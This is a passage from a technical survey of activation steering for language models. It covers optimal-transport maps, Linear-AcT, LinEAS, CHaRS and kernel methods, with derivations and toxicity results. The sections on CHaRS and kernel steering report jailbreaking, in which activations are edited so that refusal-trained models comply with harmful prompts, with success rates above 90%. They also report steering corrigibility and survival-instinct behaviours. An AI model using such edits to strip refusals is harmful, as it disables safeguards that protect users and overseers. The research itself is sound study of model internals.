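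Nobody expects real activations to be exactly Gaussian, but two of these results hold without that assumption. The map still matches the mean and covariance, because its derivation used only the groups' means and covariances. It also still moves activations by the smallest average squared distance of any edit that matches them, including edits that are not affine. Bhatia and colleagues, who credit the result to Olkin and Pukelsheim and to Dowson and Landau, show that no pairing of two groups with these covariances has a lower average squared distance.

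The proof is short. Let x be a source activation's deviation from the source mean, and let y be the deviation from the target mean after any edit that matches both moments. The squared length of W^½x − W^−½y can't be negative, so

2xᵀy ≤ xᵀWx + yᵀW⁻¹y.

Averaged over the source group, the right-hand side is tr(WΣ_S) + tr(W⁻¹Σ_T). Since W is symmetric and WΣ_SW = Σ_T, both terms equal tr(WΣ_S), and the average of xᵀy is therefore at most tr(WΣ_S). The average squared change is

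‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + tr Σ_S + tr Σ_T − 2 × (average of xᵀy),

so it is never lower than the cost of the affine map, and it equals that cost only if y = Wx. A neural network trained to match the two moments could not do it with a smaller average squared change.

### When the groups are not Gaussian

If the groups are not Gaussian, the map may fail to reproduce the rest of the target distribution. Suppose the source takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the target is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The means and variances already agree, so the map moves no points. About 68% of the target lies between −1 and 1, where the source has no points.

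The map reproduces the whole target distribution in some non-Gaussian cases too. Flamary and colleagues prove that it is the true optimal transport map whenever the target is an affine image of the source under a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, meaning a copy of the source stretched along perpendicular axes and moved. The source itself can have any shape. But there is no particular reason to expect the activations for civil comments to be such a copy of those for toxic ones.

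How much the map can miss depends on the shapes of the distributions. In *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026) study elliptical distributions, whose points of equal density form ellipsoids, as in a Gaussian, but whose tails can be heavier or lighter. They start from Gelbrich's result that the Gaussian formula for transport cost gives a lower bound on the cost between any two distributions. The formula is exact for elliptical distributions with the same kind of tail. When the tails differ, the cost is higher than the formula gives, and they work out by how much.

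A two-dimensional Gaussian and a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom can have the same mean and the identity matrix as covariance, even though the t distribution has much heavier tails. The Gaussian formula gives a transport cost of zero between them, but the results of Ansari and Rüschendorf imply a cost of about 0.40. That is nearly as much as the 0.42 due to the change in covariance in the running example. A map fitted to the mean and covariance would leave the difference between the Gaussian and the t distribution unchanged.

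### The smallest change depends on the ruler

The mean shift is the smallest edit that equalises the means under both ordinary and Mahalanobis distance. The mean-and-covariance map is less robust, because the Q that gives the smallest edit generally depends on the measure of distance.

In the earlier example, where the source has variances 4 and 1, the published formula takes a source point whose deviation from the mean is (2, 0) to a deviation of (0.96, 0.59) from the target mean. Minimising the average squared change in units of the source's own spread instead gives the matrix with rows (0.404, 0.588) and (0.147, 0.956), which takes the same point to a deviation of (0.81, 0.29). Both matrices match the target covariance exactly. Rescaling one coordinate of the activations before fitting the map, and undoing the rescaling afterwards, can also change where points end up while still matching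 the covariance.

This weakens the argument for using the map to produce counterfactuals. Later layers can be more sensitive to some directions than to others, so the edit that best preserves a text's other content could move its activation further than the map does.

### Bias by neighbours

Singh and colleagues give the map a further guarantee, which concerns clustering. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that word embeddings, vectors that each represent a single word, still cluster by gender after edits meant to remove gender bias from them. Activations of whole texts could cluster in the same way, with a man's biography mostly surrounded by other men's biographies, even if no linear classifier can detect gender. Singh and colleagues call this tendency bias by neighbours and define a version of it for whole groups. Draw two activations s and s′ independently from the source group, and an activation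 t from the target group. The expected bias by neighbours is

B = |average of ‖s − s′‖² − average of ‖s − t‖²|.

B is positive if source activations are on average closer to one another than to target activations. After the mean-and-covariance map, B is zero for any distributions (Proposition 4.3).

To prove it, note that the average squared distance between two independent random points is the squared distance between their means plus the total variance of each. The total variance is the trace of the covariance matrix. If μ_S and Σ_S now stand for the source group's mean and covariance after the edit, then

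average of ‖s − s′‖² = 2 tr Σ_S

average of ‖s − t‖² = ‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + tr Σ_S + tr Σ_T,

and subtracting one from the other gives

B = |‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + tr Σ_T − tr Σ_S|.

The map makes the means equal and the covariances equal, so every term cancels.

The proof needs only equal means and equal total variances. It doesn't use the correlations between coordinates, which the map also matches. In the running example, the average squared distance before any edit is 4 within the source group and 8 between the groups, so B is 4. The total variance is 2 in both groups, so a mean shift alone lowers the between-group average to 4 and B to zero, even though the covariances still differ as much as before.

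Where the total variances do differ, one extra number is enough. The edit

h → μ_T + k(h − μ_S), with k = √(tr Σ_T / tr Σ_S),

stretches or shrinks the source cloud by the same factor in every direction and also makes B zero. The proposition is therefore no argument for matching a full covariance matrix.

B = 0 also does not mean that the groups are well mixed. Singh and colleagues say that local neighbourhoods may still reveal the concept, since B is an average over the whole distribution. In the example, after the mean shift, the point (3, −1) is far out in the target group but ordinary in the shifted source group. If the groups are equally large, about 97% of the points close to it come from the source. With the mean-and-covariance map, that share would be half, there and everywhere else, because both groups are Gaussian.

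B can be zero even before any edit. Suppose the activations have one coordinate, the source has variance 5, the target has variance 1, and the means are 2 apart. The average squared distance between two source points is 10, and between a source point and a target point it is 4 + 5 + 1, which is also 10. The average squared distance between two target points is only 2, but B does not reflect this clustering because it uses only distances from source points. To check whether an edit has mixed the groups, one has to look at the nearest neighbours of individual activations. Singh and colleagues also did this with biographies of men and women, and found that the mean-and-covariance map mixed the genders better than the mean shift.

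## The case for matching each coordinate separately

A mean-and-covariance map for one layer of Gemma2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, needs a matrix of about 5.3 million numbers. Activation Transport (AcT), a method by Rodríguez and colleagues, edits 52 layers of that model at once. Storing a matrix for each layer would take about 1.1 GB, and a few hundred texts couldn't determine each matrix because their activations vary in only a few hundred directions. AcT instead treats each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional problem. Its main version, Linear-AcT, stores a slope and an offset for each coordinate, which takes 0.91 MB for all 52 layers, but it ignores how the coordinates vary together.

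### Transport in one dimension

In one dimension, optimal transport has a simple solution even when the distributions aren't Gaussian. It sends each quantile of the source to the same quantile of the target. For example, the source median goes to the target median, and the value that exceeds 90% of the source goes to the value that exceeds 90% of the target. In symbols,

T(x) = Q_T(F_S(x)),

where F_S(x) is the share of source values at or below x, and Q_T(p) is the value with a share p of the target below it.

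With equal numbers of source and target samples, this means sorting both lists and pairing the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. To see why no other pairing is better, take two source values x₁ ≤ x₂ and two target values y₁ ≤ y₂. Pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, instead of keeping the order, increases the total squared distance by

2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁),

which is never negative. Any pairing that breaks the order can therefore be put in order, two pairs at a time, without raising the cost.

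The exact map would require a curve for each coordinate, and a model can have millions of coordinates across its layers. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore replace each curve with a straight line.

### Fitting the line

Let x₁ ≤ … ≤ x_n be the sorted source values of one coordinate and y₁ ≤ … ≤ y_n the sorted target values. Linear-AcT uses the line ωx + b that minimises

(y₁ − ωx₁ − b)² + … + (y_n − ωx_n − b)².

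For any slope ω, the best offset makes the errors average zero, so b = μ_T − ωμ_S, where μ_S and μ_T are now the means of this one coordinate. The line therefore always matches the mean. Write uᵢ = xᵢ − μ_S and vᵢ = yᵢ − μ_T for the deviations. The sum becomes (v₁ − ωu₁)² + … + (v_n − ωu_n)², and setting its derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

ω = (u₁v₁ + … + u_nv_n) / (u₁² + … + u_n²).

The slope formula in the 2024 preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the squared target deviations in the denominator. They corrected this misprint in the version published at ICLR 2025. If the target were the source scaled to half its width, the correct slope would be 0.5, but the misprinted formula would give 2.

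For example, suppose the source values are −1, 0 and 1 and the target values are 2, 3 and 7. The target mean is 4, so the target deviations are −2, −1 and 3. The slope is (2 + 0 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and the offset is 4, so the source values become 1.5, 4 and 6.5. These edited values have the right mean, but their variance is 4.17 instead of the target's 4.67.

This shortfall follows from the formula. Let r be the correlation between the sorted lists, and σ_S and σ_T their standard deviations. The numerator of the slope is n r σ_S σ_T and the denominator is n σ_S², so

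ω = r σ_T/σ_S.

The edited values then have variance r²σ_T². This equals the target variance only if r = 1, which requires the sorted pairs to lie exactly on a line, so that the target distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the source. Otherwise r is below 1 and the edited values have too little spread. In the example, r is 0.945.

The error is small unless the two distributions have very different shapes. For a uniform distribution and a Gaussian, r is 0.977 in large samples, so the edited variance is about 95% of the target's. For a strongly lopsided exponential distribution and a Gaussian, the edited variance is about 82% of the target's. Rodríguez and colleagues say that any coordinates whose distributions have several peaks would need nonlinear maps.

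They also warn against confusing the Linear-AcT line with the map between two one-dimensional Gaussians, whose slope is σ_T/σ_S. That map is the one-dimensional case of the mean-and-covariance map, and it always matches the variance. But the Linear-AcT line leaves a smaller average squared gap between the edited source values and the target values at the same quantiles, (1 − r²)σ_T² compared with 2(1 − r)σ_T² for the Gaussian map. So when the shapes differ, a straight line can match the variance or minimize this gap, but not both.

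Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the source, and mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 in the target. A mean shift sends the source value 2 to 5, which is four standard deviations above the target mean. The Gaussian map multiplies by 0.5 and adds 3, so 2 goes to 4, which is two standard deviations above the target mean, as it was in the source. If both groups are Gaussian and the samples are large, Linear-AcT gives practically the same result. If r were 0.9, its slope would be 0.45 and 2 would go to 3.9.

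### A strength between 0 and 1

Rodríguez and colleagues control the strength α by mixing the original value with the edited one:

x → (1 − α)x + α(ωx + b).

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the map applies in full. For values in between, the group as a whole moves part of the way from source to target. In the example, with Gaussian groups and α = 0.5, the moved group has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.75. The value 2 goes to 3, which is still two standard deviations above the mean.

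A mathematical reason to keep the strength α at or below 1 is the overall slope, 1 − α(1 − ω), which falls to zero at α = 2 in the example. At that strength every source value maps to 6, and at higher strengths the order of the values is reversed.

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this makes the strength easier to interpret than in earlier methods, which multiply a fixed vector by a number without an upper limit. But for a mean shift the two formulas are identical, because mixing x with x + (μ_T − μ_S) gives x + α(μ_T − μ_S). A mean shift therefore also has a natural full strength of 1.

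The theory also doesn't guarantee that the text will show the wanted property most at α = 1, although this was roughly true in their tests. They fitted maps for seven concepts, using 700 sentences about each concept and 700 about others, and had another model judge whether the generated text contained the concept. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at an α of about 1, in a median of 87% of sentences, while a mean shift needed an α of about 2.5. Linear-AcT also reduced toxicity most at α = 1.

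### Values outside the fitted range

A few hundred texts provide little information about extreme values. To remove something such as toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore edit a coordinate only if its value lies within the range of the source values. This gates each coordinate separately rather than the whole activation. The gate matters most when the target values are more spread out than the source values, because the slope is then usually above 1 and would make an extreme value even more extreme. To add a concept, they edit every value.

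The rule was tested on Gemma2-2B with nine ranges, from the middle fifth of the source values to no limits. For Linear-AcT, the range from the lowest to the highest source value gave the least toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity by less than one point. Removing the limits raised perplexity further.

The rule can reverse the order of two values. If the highest source value in the example were 3, the map would send 2.9 to 4.45 but leave 3.1 unchanged. With 500 source texts, a new value from the same distribution has about a 0.4% chance of falling outside the fitted range, so on average about nine of a layer's 2,304 coordinates fall outside their ranges. The share is probably larger during generation, because the ranges are fitted to averages over tokens, which vary less than single tokens do.

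### An edit that costs nothing to run

If the strength is fixed, a model can apply the map without any extra computation. Suppose a linear layer computes gz + d for one coordinate of its output, and the edit multiplies the result by ω and adds b. Together they give

ω(gz + d) + b = (ωg)z + (ωd + b),

so replacing g with ωg and d with ωd + b builds the edit into the layer's weights. The same works when the output depends on many inputs, since ω multiplies all their weights.

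A full matrix W can be built into a linear layer in much the same way, so matching each coordinate separately has no advantage over the mean-and-covariance map in this respect once the weights are in place. Neither edit can be built in with the range rule, because an edit that switches off for extreme values is no longer linear. A model that uses the rule has to store two limits for each coordinate, another 0.91 MB for Gemma2-2B, and check them as it runs. The extra computation is still tiny compared with the model's own matrix multiplications.

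### Fitting one layer after another

Editing an early layer changes what later layers receive, so maps fitted separately to the unedited model may not work together. Rodríguez and colleagues instead fit the maps in order from the first layer to the last, fitting each one to activations from the model with all earlier maps in place.

In all six comparisons, which covered Linear-AcT and a mean shift on two models, fitting the maps in order gave lower toxicity than fitting them all at once on the unedited model. But the gains were small, and all were within the variation between runs. With Linear-AcT in Gemma2-2B's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, toxicity was 0.56% instead of 0.65%. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose slightly each time.

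The published definition may limit the benefit because it runs both the source and the target texts through the maps already fitted. Suppose the first map is a mean shift and the next layer passes its input on unchanged. The first map moves the source mean onto the original target mean, but it also moves the target mean by the same amount. The gap between the means stays the same, so the next map shifts the source again. If the target texts ran through the unedited model instead, the gap would be gone and the next map would do nothing.

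### Earlier methods as slopes and offsets

Rodríguez and colleagues use the same form, ωx + b, to compare their method with eight earlier ones. Their list includes the methods of Turner, Li and Panickssery and their colleagues, along with RePE and EAST, which also add a vector. It also includes Det-zero and AURA, which some of the same Apple researchers developed. Mean-AcT is their name for Activation Transport with every slope fixed at 1.

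| Method | Slope | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | Target mean |
| AURA | 1 minus a score for how well the coordinate separates the groups | 0 |
| Activation addition (Turner) | 1 | Difference between two prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery) | 1 | Difference of means |
| Inference-time intervention (Li), mean version | 1 | Difference of means |
| Inference-time intervention (Li), classifier version | 1 | Vector from a linear classifier |
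| RePE | 1 | Difference between two prompts, computed for each input |
| EAST | 1 | Approximately the target mean |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted to the sorted values | Target mean minus slope times source mean |

Six of the eight earlier methods have a slope of 1, so they leave the spread unchanged. Det-zero sends every value to the target mean, which matches the mean but removes all the variation. AURA shrinks values towards zero even when the target mean is far from zero, and it shrinks them most in the coordinates that best separate toxic from civil text.

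The comparison shows that these methods share a form, but not that they all approximate optimal transport. A classifier's weights, for instance, can point well away from the difference of means. The methods also differ in more than slope and offset. Most of the earlier ones use the last token and require a search for the best layer or attention head, while AcT averages over tokens and can edit many layers at once. Mean-AcT shares these features with Linear-AcT, so comparing those two methods tests the slope more fairly than comparing Linear-AcT with older methods. The two methods scored about the same on toxicity.

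### What separate coordinates miss

In the earlier two-dimensional example, both groups are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. Linear-AcT therefore fits a slope of 1 to each coordinate and reduces to the mean shift, which leaves the covariance unchanged instead of moving it to the target's 0.8.

No choice of positive slopes would help, because scaling each coordinate separately never changes the correlation between two coordinates. The correlation is 0 in the source, so it stays 0 after any such edit.

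The result also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along the target's slant. The source is still round, but the target now has variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and no covariance. Linear-AcT then fits slopes of 1.342 and 0.447, which makes it identical to the mean-and-covariance map. So how well the method works depends on whether the model's coordinates line up with the directions in which the groups differ in spread.

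Editing several layers can make up for some of this. If the next layer adds the two coordinates, their sum has variance 2 in the shifted source group and 3.6 in the target group. A map fitted to that sum would correct the difference with a slope of 1.342. But this corrects only combinations that the model has already computed, and it leaves the original pair of coordinates unchanged.

To check their fits, Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the distributions of single coordinates before and after editing. In each layer they chose the coordinate with the largest remaining error relative to the groups' means and spreads, and even there the edited source overlapped the target well. A shift along a classifier's weights often missed the target. The plots suggest that a straight line is good enough for one coordinate at a time, but they can't show whether the correlations between coordinates are wrong.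 They acknowledge that treating coordinates as independent is a simplification to save computation and memory, and they plan to study joint distributions.

### Training every layer together

Some of the same researchers later replaced the layer-by-layer fit with one that trains all the maps together. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) calls this method linear end-to-end activation steering, or LinEAS. Like Linear-AcT, it uses one slope and one offset for each coordinate.

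Separate fits can work badly together. In one of their comparisons, adding the difference of means after every block of Gemma2-2B, using 32 sentences from each group, lowered its MMLU score from 53.0% to 26.9%, barely above guessing. This is probably because the residual stream carries each shift forward, so later layers receive all the earlier shifts on top of their own. Shifting only the middle layer kept the score at 51.5% but did not reduce toxicity. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), fitting the layers in order, as Linear-AcT does, only partly resolves such inconsistencies.

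To train LinEAS, the researchers run the source texts through the model with all the maps in place, and the target texts through the unedited model. For each coordinate of each layer, they sort the n values from each group and compute the average squared gap,

(1/n) [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_n − y_n)²],

which is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two samples, the cost of the best one-dimensional transport. The loss is the sum of these gaps over all coordinates and layers. Gradient descent then adjusts every slope and offset to reduce it, typically over 1,000 steps. An early map that helps its own layer but disrupts a later one therefore raises the loss.

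The LinEAS loss still compares one coordinate at a time. If the two-dimensional example were the only layer, a mean shift would bring the expected gaps to zero, so minimizing the loss would not require changing the correlation either.

LinEAS can also include a penalty that pushes slopes towards 1 and offsets towards 0, which leaves many coordinates, or even whole layers, unedited. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, LinEAS with this penalty edited only about 1% of the coordinates. Toxicity stayed about as low as without the penalty, and perplexity and MMLU scores improved.

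#### Results with few texts

For the main toxicity test, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted each method to just 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. When each method was applied to the type of layer where it worked best, LinEAS reduced the share of Gemma2-2B's continuations on RealToxicityPrompts that were toxic from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Linear-AcT reduced it to 1.60%. But LinEAS edited twice as many coordinates as Linear-AcT, and it raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 14.79 to 15.46, while Linear-AcT left perplexity almost unchanged.

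Comparing the methods in the same layers removes this difference. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses to Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a harder set of 2,546 prompts:

| Model | Layers edited | Unedited | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Normalisation | 13.4 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | Attention output | 13.4 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Normalisation | 18.6 | 24.3 | 12.1 |
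| DeepSeek-7B | Attention output | 18.6 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Normalisation | 23.1 | 25.5 | 12.7 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Attention output | 23.1 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Joint training makes the largest difference in the normalisation layers, where Linear-AcT made two of the three models more toxic than with no edit. In the attention outputs, LinEAS and Linear-AcT are much closer, and Linear-AcT is slightly better on Gemma2-2B. On DeepSeek-7B, LinEAS is better in those layers but has a lower MMLU score, 46.4% compared with 47.7%.

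With 1,024 sentences in each group, LinEAS loses much of its advantage over Linear-AcT. On the harder prompts, it still produces far fewer toxic responses on Gemma2-2B (3.5% compared with 6.1%), but Linear-AcT does slightly better on Qwen-1.5B and about the same on DeepSeek-7B. The classifier-based shift of Li and colleagues did better than either method on Gemma2-2B, with 2.7%, and caused less damage than LinEAS as measured by perplexity and MMLU. The results therefore support joint training mainly when there are few texts to fit.

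The researchers also trained a stronger competitor by reinforcement learning, using the test's own toxicity classifier as the reward. With 32 sentences, LinEAS roughly matched it on RealToxicityPrompts for Gemma2-2B and Qwen-1.5B, but not on the harder prompts, where the competitor reduced Qwen-1.5B's toxicity to 7.9%. Fitting took 16 seconds for Linear-AcT, 564 for LinEAS and 5,940 for reinforcement learning. LinEAS may sometimes need fewer steps. In the code for the published paper, *LinEAS* (2025), Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues report that 50 steps with a higher learning rate already give good results for most edits to image models.

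#### Combining two concepts

A user may want text with two properties at once, which means applying one map after the other. With slopes and offsets, this gives

x → ω₂(ω₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The second map's slope multiplies the first map's offset, so a slope of 0.5 would halve the first concept's shift. The second map is also applied to values unlike those used to fit it.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with maps for five concepts, including elephants, fishing and football, each fitted to 50 sentences about the concept and 50 about generic situations. They had Gemma2-2B continue "Once upon a time" 200 times for each map or pair of maps, and another model checked the continuations for the concepts. With a single map, the concept appeared in 82% of Linear-AcT's continuations, compared with 73% for LinEAS without the sparsity penalty. With two maps, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of Linear-AcT's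 continuations, compared with 16% for LinEAS without the penalty and 19% with it. Prompting the model to include both concepts worked 17% of the time.

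## The case for more than one map

The edits described so far fit one affine map to each layer, but sometimes no affine map is good enough. The earlier example had a two-valued source and a Gaussian target. If the groups are swapped, the source is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has half its points at −1 and half at 1. The means and variances still agree, so neither the mean shift nor the mean-and-covariance map moves any activation. Linear-AcT would multiply every value by about 0.80, which narrows the source but leaves its peak at 0, where the target has no points. An affine map can only turn a Gaussian into another Gaussian, so it can't produce the target's two peaks.

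Two maps, one for each half of the source, get closer to the target. The negative half has mean −0.80 and the positive half has mean 0.80, so shifting them by −0.20 and 0.20 respectively centres them on −1 and 1. Each half still keeps its standard deviation of 0.60.

Activations for a real concept might also form several clusters. Toxic comments, for example, include insults, threats and obscenity. If the activations for these types lie in different regions, each region may need a different edit.

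### Shifting each cluster

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, published in March 2026, builds such an edit and calls it CHaRS. The method has three steps.

First, it splits each group into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps. The source centres are a₁, …, a_K and the target centres are b₁, …, b_K.

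Next, it decides how much of each source cluster to send to each target cluster. These amounts form a table P, whose rows must add up to the source clusters' shares of the points and whose columns must add up to the target clusters' shares. CHaRS chooses the table that minimises

Σ P_ij ‖a_i − b_j‖² + λ Σ P_ij log P_ij,

where the sums run over all pairs of clusters. The first term is the transport cost. The second, the entropic term, favours tables that spread each source cluster over several target clusters. A small λ gives a sharp plan, which mostly pairs nearby clusters, and a large λ gives a blurred one. A fast procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by rescaling the rows and columns in turn.

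Finally, each pair of clusters has a shift b_j − a_i, and an activation h receives a weighted average of these shifts:

h → h + α Σ r_ij(h) (b_j − a_i).

The weight r_ij(h) is proportional to P_ij exp(−‖h − a_i‖²/2σ²), so clusters near h get more weight. In the example, a sharp plan sends the negative half to −1 and the positive half to 1, with shifts of −0.20 and 0.20. If the weights for an activation near 1 are 0.9 on the positive cluster and 0.1 on the negative one, the activation moves by 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.16.

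The theory behind CHaRS treats each cluster as a Gaussian, so each pair of clusters could have its own mean-and-covariance map. CHaRS instead uses a shift for each pair, which doesn't match the spread within clusters, because covariance estimates are noisy when there are few samples. The researchers also tried using a variance for each coordinate, but this made results worse on one model, both with five clusters and with one.

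#### Evidence for clusters

The researchers grouped Gemma2-9B's activations for harmful instructions into ten clusters and found a plausible label for each, such as malware or fraud planning. This is weak evidence that the concept has separate parts, because k-means returns K clusters even when the data have no gaps, as it would for the single Gaussian in the example. Some clusters also seem to follow the wording of the requests. All the instructions listed for the fraud cluster begin with "Outline", and all those for misinformation begin with "Write".

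#### Results on jailbreaking and toxicity

The main test was jailbreaking, which means getting a model trained to refuse harmful requests to comply with them. The source set was 416 harmful prompts and the target set was 512 harmless ones. CHaRS succeeded more often than a mean shift on all seven models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The success rate rose from 91.4% to 98.1% on Gemma2-9B and from 94.2% to 95.2% on Qwen2.5-14B. There were 104 test prompts, so the gains were between one and seven prompts per model.

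The researchers tried values of K, the number of clusters, from 1 to 15 and found no clear trend. For the models in this comparison, the headline result is the best from that sweep. The mean shift is the case K = 1, so there was no number of clusters to tune. Picking the best of many settings on the test itself tends to exaggerate a method's advantage.

How clusters are paired can matter more than how many there are. On Qwen2.5-7B with five clusters, the transport plan reached 95.2%, pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour reached 76.9%, and pairing all clusters equally reached 42.3%. The mean shift reached 91.4%. With the best number of clusters for each rule, nearest-neighbour pairing came within one prompt of the transport plan.

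For toxicity, they compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, fitting both layer by layer. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations and the perplexity on Wikipedia:

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, Linear-AcT | Toxicity, CHaRS | Perplexity, Linear-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 9.32 | 9.85 |
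| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 10.36 | 10.61 |

CHaRS produced less toxic text on all three models, though on Gemma2-2B the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. It also raised perplexity on all three. The toxicity comparison doesn't include a mean shift, so it can't show whether the clusters caused the improvement.

### Climbing a kernel score

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, avoid clusters altogether. Their October 2026 method compares an activation with every activation in both groups, using a kernel, a function k(h, y) that measures how similar two activations are. The score of an activation h is

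S(h) = average of k(h, y) over the target group − average of k(h, y) over the source group.

With a Gaussian kernel, k(h, y) = exp(−‖h − y‖²/2σ²), the score is high where target activations are more common than source activations.

Statisticians already use this function in the kernel two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test finds the function whose average differs most between the samples, among all functions of limited size that the kernel can build. Abdullaev and colleagues show that this function, called the witness function, equals S up to a constant factor. The test uses it to measure the overall difference between the samples, while the steering method moves each activation in a direction that increases the function's value.

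In full, the method looks for the new activation h′ that maximises

S(h′) − (λ/2) ‖h′ − h‖²,

where the second term is a penalty on the distance moved (this λ is unrelated to the one in CHaRS). In practice, the researchers usually take a single step in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and for most experiments they set the penalty to zero. The length of the step then limits the distance instead.

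#### What different kernels detect

The choice of kernel determines which differences between groups the method can use. With the linear kernel k(h, y) = hᵀy, the direction of steepest ascent is μ_T − μ_S for every activation, which gives the mean shift. With the kernel (hᵀy + c)², the direction is

2(M_T − M_S)h + 2c(μ_T − μ_S),

where M is the average of yyᵀ over a group, a second moment taken without subtracting the mean. This kernel can use differences in spread, but in the opening example both terms are zero. A Gaussian kernel gives a score of zero everywhere only if the two distributions are identical, so it detects any difference, given enough data.

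In the example with σ = 0.5, the score is −0.31 at 0, −0.10 at 0.5 and 0.20 at 1, with peaks near −1.13 and 1.13. The peaks lie slightly beyond the target points because the source group pushes activations away from 0. A step of length 0.5 moves an activation from 0.5 to 1, where half of the target lies, but it also moves one from 1 to 1.5, where the score drops to 0.12. Abdullaev and colleagues prove that a short enough step always raises the score, but they tune the length because their bound can be too cautious. They also acknowledge that using the same number of steps for every token wastes computation on tokens that are already close to the target.

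A kernel may detect a difference in principle that the edit makes little use of. If h were equally far from all the stored activations, every kernel value would be the same, the terms in h would cancel, and the step would point along the difference of means. Distances between points with thousands of coordinates often vary little, so a Gaussian kernel may behave more like a linear one than the one-dimensional example suggests.

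#### Results

Abdullaev and colleagues fitted the methods to 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and chose the layer and strength on separate validation prompts, with a limit on how much perplexity could rise. These are the percentages of successful jailbreaks on 100 new prompts:

| Model | Mean shift | CHaRS | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 92.3 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76 | 77.3 | 86 |
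| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 95 | 94 |

The kernel method has a clear lead only on Gemma, and with 100 prompts even a ten-point lead could be partly luck. CHaRS leads the mean shift by only about one point on each model. Two of the inventors of CHaRS took part in this study, so an unfair reimplementation is unlikely to explain the smaller gap.

Another test used a prompt that discouraged a behaviour in Gemma-2-9B and measured how far steering could restore it. The probability of an answer showing hallucination was 24.0% without steering, 44.0% with a mean shift and 55.0% with the kernel method. CHaRS raised it only to 25.8%. The kernel method also beat the mean shift by about ten percentage points on corrigibility and nine on preferring immediate rewards. For sycophancy and the survival instinct, no method changed the probability by more than about half a point.

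### A bridge on a sphere

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues observe in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (July 2026) that activations at one layer have similar lengths. Their method, COBRAS, therefore changes only an activation's direction, moving it over the surface of a sphere. It uses a Schrödinger bridge, the random motion that carries the source distribution to the target while staying as close as possible to undirected diffusion. Fitting the bridge to finite samples is an entropic transport problem like the one in CHaRS, except that it pairs individual activations instead of clusters.

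Each activation moves towards a weighted average of the target samples and away from a weighted average of the source samples. The weights depend on the fitted transport and on how close each sample is to the activation. COBRAS has a gate that weakens or switches off the edit when a prompt's activation lies far from the fitting data. Without the gate, COBRAS could still make a large edit to an activation unlike any of the samples, because it rescales the direction to a fixed length. The kernel method also uses a fixed length but has no gate.

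Dalili and colleagues report that COBRAS beats earlier methods in nearly all their tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity on four models, while largely preserving performance on unrelated tasks.

### How much of a clustered map is the mean shift

Makarov, in his October 2026 study, asks what clusters add to the difference of means. He first proves that the cluster shifts always average out to that difference. Let p_i be the share of source points in cluster i, and let D_i be the vector from its centre to the average of the target centres that the plan sends it to. Then

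p₁D₁ + … + p_K D_K = μ_T − μ_S,

whatever the plan. The average of the starting points, weighted by cluster size, is the source mean. Each target cluster receives exactly its own share of the points, so the average of the destinations is the target mean. In the opening example, the shifts of −0.20 and 0.20 average to zero, the difference of means.

If w_i(h) is the total weight that an activation h gives to cluster i, the push on h at strength 1 is therefore

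(μ_T − μ_S) + Σ (w_i(h) − p_i) D_i.

A clustered map can differ from a mean shift only where these weights differ from the cluster sizes.

In the code released with CHaRS for toxicity, the kernel values for the four clusters hardly differ. The code fits the clusters to averages over whole texts but edits single tokens. The cluster centres lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is about equally distant from all four. For a typical token, the largest kernel value is only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest, and the average push differs from the difference of means by at most 2.7% of its length.

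Makarov then generated text with Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, a small open model from IBM. When he edited one layer at a strength of 2, CHaRS and the mean shift gave identical continuations for about half the prompts. He also ran the CHaRS code at every layer and compared it with Mean-AcT, the mean-shift version of Activation Transport. He had decided beforehand to count the methods as equivalent if the uncertainty interval for their difference stayed within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The methods met this standard in all eight tests, one for each combination of measure, model and strength.

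These results are for toxicity on two small models. Makarov did not test jailbreaking, where CHaRS fits its clusters to the last token of each prompt. When he fitted the toxicity maps to last tokens, CHaRS did better than the mean shift on Granite.

### Comparisons at equal strength and at matched toxicity

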